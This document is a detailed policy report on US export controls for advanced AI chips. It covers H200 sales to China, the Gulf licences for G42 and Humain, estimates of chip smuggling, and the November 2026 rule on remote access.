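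The administration could argue that the payment was a voluntary agreement and not a tax, but this is weak if the company cannot get its licence without agreeing to pay. It could also argue that an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not exported from any American state. That argument is stronger, at least on the constitutional point, but it does not address the ban on licence fees. Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to sue, but they wanted the licences.

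The tariff on the H200 is easier to defend because it is legally a charge on an import. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026) bases it on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has read that power broadly, and in 1976 it allowed a president to charge licence fees on imported oil.

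Even so, Khawam reports that critics question the tariff's legality, and their doubts are understandable. The Commerce Department sent Trump the investigation that justifies the tariff on 22 December, two weeks after he announced the 25 percent. The imports that supposedly threaten national security enter the country only because another rule requires them to. Sending the chips through the United States also weakens the argument about Taiwan, because an H200 that leaves an American laboratory for China is plainly exported from a state. A court could look at the scheme's form and uphold it, or look at its effect and call it an export tax collected a few days early.

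The tariff is also open to objection on policy grounds. If a chip is too dangerous to sell to China, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it safer. If it is safe to sell, the tariff only makes American chips more expensive than Huawei's, which works against the administration's stated aim of keeping Chinese customers.

### The argument for selling

Supporters of the sales had three main reasons, the first of which was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. AI developers write their programs for a particular maker's chips and software, and switching to another maker takes time and money. David Sacks argued that if Chinese AI runs on American chips, the United States keeps some leverage over it. Supporters also argued that if Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will help find and fix the faults in its software, giving Huawei a better product to sell around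 the world.

Supporters also wanted to deny the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon a protected home market. Finally, they argued that sales in China give American companies money to spend on research. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

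The critics replied that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" preventing it from overtaking the United States. On this view, selling the H200 gives China chips it cannot make itself, in exchange for leverage the United States may never use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips.

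Much of this disagreement depends on what limits Huawei's production. If Huawei makes few chips because it has few customers, Nvidia's sales take business from it and slow its growth. But if Chinese factories cannot produce more, Huawei will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and each H200 adds to China's total. The evidence from 2026, including the low Chinese output that Khawam reports, favours the second explanation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Prices do not usually rise like that when domestic chips are a good substitute and easy to get.

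The dependence argument is stronger over the long term, because Chinese factories will not always be short of capacity. But it works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent, and Beijing can see that risk too. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told Chinese state media in January that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". Officials reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. According to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), Sacks was saying by mid-January that China was rejecting the H200.

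The argument about research money is the weakest of the three. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, and Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from licensed sales. If Nvidia can plan without that revenue, it probably does not need it to pay for research.

### What BIS approved

The public learned the details of the licences on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. Companies asked to send China 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them.

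Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the figures for four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |

All four were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire said the approvals called into question "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". But BIS approved some of the licences before the Pentagon listed the buyers, and the January rule excludes military users and companies on certain other lists, but not every company on the Pentagon's. The committee also found that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", which is still hard to understand. Mast said some of Nvidia's applications also named suspected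 "smuggling fronts".

Rasgon thought the figures showed that BIS had been selective, because it approved only about one chip in four. But companies can request more chips than they expect to get, so the share approved is a poor measure of selectivity. On 19 December, before the rule existed, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. The rule's volume limit, which one estimate put at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, is a more useful comparison. BIS's approvals came close to that number within months, so the limit may explain the refusals better than careful vetting does. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. In response to the criticism, BIS noted that several agencies take part in licensing decisions.

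### What China bought

Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. BIS's records from 11 May list the licensed chips as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

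By then, Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. In July it had told companies that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but that it wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. This policy makes good sense for China because its companies get American chips for the work that domestic chips do worst, while Huawei keeps much of the rest of the market. It also creates little of the Chinese dependence on American chips that Sacks hoped for.

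In early November, AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing the $2.4 billion in those accounts by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

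The same Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and do not need a special licence. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price. The argument over the H200 therefore concerned only part of the American computing power that China could legally buy.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions would be enough to explain the halt, since chips had already piled up in Hong Kong. But the political climate in Washington had also changed. The day before,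 the Commerce Department had issued its rule against Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work.

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed that rule and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. That was true of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the H200 was still eligible for a licence in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports, however, that Congress was preparing to give itself 30 days to block such licences.

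## On what terms did the Gulf states get advanced chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences for advanced AI chips since late 2023, when BIS extended its rules to countries that raise missile concerns. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one company in each country buy up to 35,000 Nvidia chips, each far more powerful than the H200. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for chips going to the Emirati government and a short list of companies in the UAE, but Saudi buyers still need licences.

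### Energy, money and Huawei

AI data centres need a lot of electricity, and both countries can generate it cheaply, but supply is limited even there. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus planned in Abu Dhabi could, at full capacity, use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

Both governments also have money to invest. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund co-owns the AI company Humain with the state oil company Aramco, which paid $2.6 billion for a 49 percent stake (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). American laboratories want Gulf money. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

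Washington worried mainly about China. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it promised to phase out the equipment and sold the shares. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. So before Trump returned to office, G42 had already made concessions in the hope of getting American chips.

### What the companies announced and what they have built

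During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the UAE and the United States agreed on an AI cooperation framework and announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters report that the cluster would hold about 100,000 chips. Saudi Arabia signed its own partnership, and in November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hancock (2026) recounts in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the Commerce Department licensed 35,000 a few hours later.

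| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain; 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's xAI |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, for Humain |
| Position in late 2026 | Stargate UAE under construction; first 200 MW due by the end of the year | Some AMD systems running; about 27,000 Nvidia chips planned, in phases |

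The AMD systems are the clearest evidence that chips are in use in either country. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported in August 2026 that the systems were serving Humain's customers. The 27,000 Nvidia chips are part of a plan for up to 84 megawatts of AI computing that Humain published in October. Of that, 50 megawatts is for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

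Humain's plan works out at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, G42's 35,000 licensed chips would use roughly 110 megawatts, about 2 percent of the planned campus's power capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks the site by satellite, projects that the campus will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s in early 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. That would take many times more chips than the 2025 licence allowed.

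In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base that American aircraft use (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project after the attacks (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). It would probably build several smaller sites, some underground, instead of a single ten-square-mile one. G42 said work was on schedule, and the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026) reports that the first phase will go ahead with stronger protection against air attack.

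### Converting one licence into TPP

The licences are for GB300s or their equivalent. At 4-bit precision, one GB300 processor performs about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At 8 bits the speed is about 5,000 trillion, which gives only 40,000, and BIS counts the higher figure. One licence therefore comes to:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP.

That equals about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the cap the diffusion rule would have put on ordinary licences for the whole UAE from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two of these processors. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, the licence covers twice as much computing power.

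A group of 35,000 GB300 processors is large enough for frontier training. Each processor can perform about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 percent of that speed, the group would reach 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about 33 days.

### Conditions the public cannot read

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. It says BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, and BIS promised to monitor compliance. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether G42 must count its chips, screen its customers or protect model weights to any particular standard. The government later published much more about the conditions for selling H200s to China, although the GB300 has nearly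 four times the H200's TPP.

The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions a commitment to "matching investments" in US AI infrastructure, but gives no amounts or deadlines. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists Emirati investments in data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals as part of the same partnership. The commitment weakens the objection that the deals move computing power abroad that companies would otherwise have built in the United States, but it does not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure.

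### From licences to a list of approved buyers

The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise weapons concerns and into a group of close partners. It also eased exports of military equipment and satellites to the country. BIS cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for that help.

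Most companies in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips. Sellers can ship without one only if the final recipient and every end user are on BIS's approved list. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies
- G42 and the related company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

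The rule does not limit how many chips these buyers can get or set a security standard for their data centres, so any security requirements must come from separate agreements. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep it. BIS did not explain what becoming American would involve. In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. New American shareholders would not necessarily control the company, and its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

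Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can review and contest ordinary licence applications, have no stated part in the decision. Leaving them out makes approval faster, but it removes a check where it matters most, because a company on the list can buy as many chips as it likes.

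### Should frontier data centres be in the Gulf?

Supporters see the deals as a way to tie the region to American technology before China can tie it to its own. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy" and lists the precedent it sets for regulating AI cooperation as one of its benefits to the United States. This argument is stronger for the Gulf than for China. Beijing limits purchases of American chips to protect its own chipmakers, while the UAE has no comparable industry to protect and wants as many American chips as it can get. G42 had also given up Chinese suppliers to get them.

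The critics fear that China could obtain the chips themselves or use them over a network. Physical diversion from a large, known site is the lesser danger, because GB300s usually come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, and G42 would risk its whole supply if it let them disappear. Renting is easier to hide, and critics fear that G42's computing power could end up leased to Beijing (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

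BIS partly answered the critics in November. Its new rule on remote access requires a licence for chips in any data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to 200 GB300s, or less than 1 percent of G42's 2025 licence. Approved buyers in the UAE are not exempt, because BIS wrote in July that their status did not override its end-use controls, and the new requirement is an end-use control. But the rule depends on companies knowing who their customers are and on BIS being able to check, which may be easier in the UAE because BIS has an export control officer there.

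Theft of model weights is a separate risk that remains even when the tenant is American. If OpenAI runs a model in Abu Dhabi, the weights must be on machines there. Local staff may have physical access to those machines, and the Emirati state has police powers over the site. Since the US repealed the diffusion rule, protection of the weights has depended on the companies and on any security terms in the unpublished agreements.

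Another question is who would ultimately control a frontier training site in an autocracy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies without competitive national elections, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. US export law still applies to the chips abroad, but without Emirati consent, American inspectors cannot enter a building in Abu Dhabi and American courts cannot enforce orders there. If Congress later limited dangerous training runs, it could apply the limits to American companies there, but checking what they or their hosts were doing would be harder. Washington could cut off new chips and technical support, but the installed chips would keep working for years.

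The seriousness of this risk depends on scale. G42's original licence covered a small number of chips compared with what American companies have at home. The campus as announced would be much larger, and the July rule removed the limit that would have prevented expansion to that scale. The diffusion rule capped the share of its computing power that a universal operator could put in any one such country at 7 percent, and no published term of the Gulf agreements replaces that cap.

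### The allegations about MGX

In the July rule, BIS wrote that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is an Emirati state-backed investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that MGX had used USD1, a stablecoin from a company affiliated with the Trump family, to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1's issuer keeps a dollar in reserve for each coin it sells and can earn interest on the reserves. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

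Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and its possible national security risks. In answer to earlier questions about the family's businesses, the White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there are no conflicts of interest. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's controls on sensitive goods and its military partnership with the United States. A company the rule favours had done business that could profit the president's family, but the documented facts do not establish that this business influenced the rule.

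### What Washington got for the chips

Licensing gave the United States bargaining power because no other country could supply comparable chips in such numbers. The United States used that power to move G42 away from Chinese suppliers, obtain investment at home and press G42 to become American. In July 2026 it also used chip access to reward military help, a purpose that had little to do with how the UAE would use the chips.

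The United States still has more bargaining power over Saudi Arabia than over the UAE. Humain's licence covers about 6 percent of the Nvidia chips the company said it wanted, so Humain has good reason to keep to the terms if it hopes for more. In the UAE, G42's approval comes up again in April 2027, but the approvals for the government and the eight American companies have no expiry date. BIS could still withdraw them by changing the rule, but that would now mean a dispute with a military partner, and Gulf governments are also potential investors in the laboratories that would lose the capacity. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that he expected Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain to survive Jensen Huang's departure because they rest on agreements between governments.

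None of the published conditions concerns testing models for dangerous abilities or keeping them under human control. The unpublished security requirements may protect weights from theft, which would also reduce the risk of misuse. BIS could also have made G42's access depend on reporting large training runs and letting American officials test the resulting models. It could add such terms when G42 next applies, though it has not said it plans to.

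## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips in three ways. Smugglers buy the chips through companies in other countries and ship them to China. Chinese firms have also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and they rent computing power from data centres abroad. Smuggling is illegal, and sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries have required a licence since 2023. Renting was generally legal until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it in November 2026.

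Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new American licences by November 2026.

### How smuggling works

A smuggling operation usually begins with a company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore that can buy the chips without attracting much attention. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes two versions. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider as a front, order in bulk from server makers or chip companies, and ship part of each order to China.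 Chinese sellers told journalists they worked with several distributors at once and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

Smugglers have also learned to fool inspectors. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines, so an inspector who checked only the serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. The Information uncovered the trick in December 2024, and Gregory Allen, an export-control analyst, described it to the House science committee.

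Profits from smuggling chips into China are high. One broker in Epoch AI's records handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. In another case, Epoch AI values the chips at about $25,000 each before resale. Reselling the chips is not a crime in China, so the people most exposed to prosecution are those who get them out of other countries.

Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. His industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024.

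### The main prosecutions

In the largest case, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send China $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. The indictment did not name the company, according to FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

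Prosecutors say the servers went through a company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Epoch AI says the indictment details $510 million of servers reaching China in April and May 2025, while FDD puts the figure at $150 million.

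Most of the other cases are much smaller. A company called Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s, and according to its plea deal, the chips were believed to have reached China. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud in February 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, is accused there of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

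Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that indicate Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the documents, a drone distributor owns the servers and bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legitimate supply chains. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of roughly 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion had been detected, with a middle value of 25 percent.

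The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The first method gives a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The number of actual chips is lower because many were B200s, which are more powerful than H100s.

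Epoch AI compares its results with the earlier CNAS estimate and with one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Years covered | Chips smuggled | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its market method on the CNAS model. All three also rely on much the same press reports.

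The Super Micro case and the allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore company discussed below, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI's range allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips reached China. Its low end, 211,000 chips, is therefore cautious, but still about five times the number of licensed H200s that Grunewald thinks had arrived.

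### Evidence from trade records

Customs data can help check these estimates without relying on indictments or informants. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips at the prices Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro case. Smugglers would produce this pattern if they lied to Malaysian customs but declared the goods on arrival in China.

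The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher total. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Their figure excludes chips Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. But a working data centre also needs power for cooling, networking and other equipment. The Saudi company Humain's plans allow 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 480,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate. SemiAnalysis's figure also includes chips that arrived in 2026.

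*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in early December, presents some of the firm's evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap is weaker evidence of lawbreaking than it seems, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts toward China's figure but not Taiwan's, whether or not anyone broke the law.

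The prices are better evidence, and they make it likely that many of the servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes contained AI chips. The servers' average value was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs, and it rose sharply in 2026. But the 1.5-gigawatt total also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it.

### Buying through foreign subsidiaries

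A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad to buy chips for a data centre there. The licence requirement for the strongest chips was unclear for a year after BIS stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule.

A subsidiary can also rent chips instead of buying them. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, used a Singapore subsidiary called Spring to get computing power from a data centre in Norway. The British company Nscale ran the data centre, and Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly when it filed to sell shares in the United States.

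A company can also have close ties to China without having its headquarters or ultimate parent there. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took the company's Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald. A lender can have great influence over a borrower without being its parent company. When *New York Times* reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said most of the directors were in China.

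### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent any Nvidia chip, provided the chip stayed outside China and belonged to a company without a Chinese parent. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the agency's export regulations. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that move to a foreign country or person, and a customer who rents a server receives only its output.

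Renting chips was safer than smuggling them and avoided the black-market markup. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called it "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around controls on physical chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

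One argument for allowing Chinese companies to rent chips is that a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer, while the US government cannot switch off a chip that is already in China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in an article for CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. But a company that has trained a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them, so cutting it off afterwards only prevents further training.

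### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials also suspect that some of its chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Grunewald cites reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them.

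Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found in those warehouses. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The 50,000 chips missing from the first audit are therefore a reason for suspicion, but they do not establish how many chips were smuggled.

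The government's handling of the case also came under scrutiny. In a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce and Justice Departments said Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. They said that in June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore police, and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

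Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises allegations about contact between Nvidia and BIS during the investigation, which the *New York Times* attributed to unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed the BIS officials on the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed the company to contact them. The officials declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

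A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted properly and was "aggressively enforcing its rules". The Justice Department does not comment on continuing investigations. It handles criminal prosecutions, so the transfer doesn't by itself suggest that anyone suppressed the case. But BIS can restrict exports to a company without a criminal conviction, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, concern for the trade truce affected enforcement as well as chip licensing.

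Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. It says it asked for American help in September 2025 and received little. No American charges against the company were public as of 1 December 2026.

The affair became a political crisis in early November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. While he was out of the job, the administration issued its long-delayed rule on remote access. AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) reports that Nvidia had reinstated him by 23 November.

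The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were already completing the rule and that it could help Commerce answer its critics. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council both directed the work and wrote the rule. BIS normally writes export rules itself, so this suggests the White House and Treasury no longer wanted to leave the matter to Commerce.

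### What the November rule does

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section requires a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

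"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips concerned. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the limits:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

This limit is low for frontier training. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would need about ten and a half years to reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the limit.

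A Chinese company might try to rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. This should work fairly well against training runs, which depend on fast links between chips. It is less effective against inference, because unlinked data centres can each run a copy of a finished model.

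A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. These standards make it harder for a seller to ignore warning signs, such as an unknown company ordering thousands of servers, but a well-disguised Chinese owner could still deceive an honest seller.

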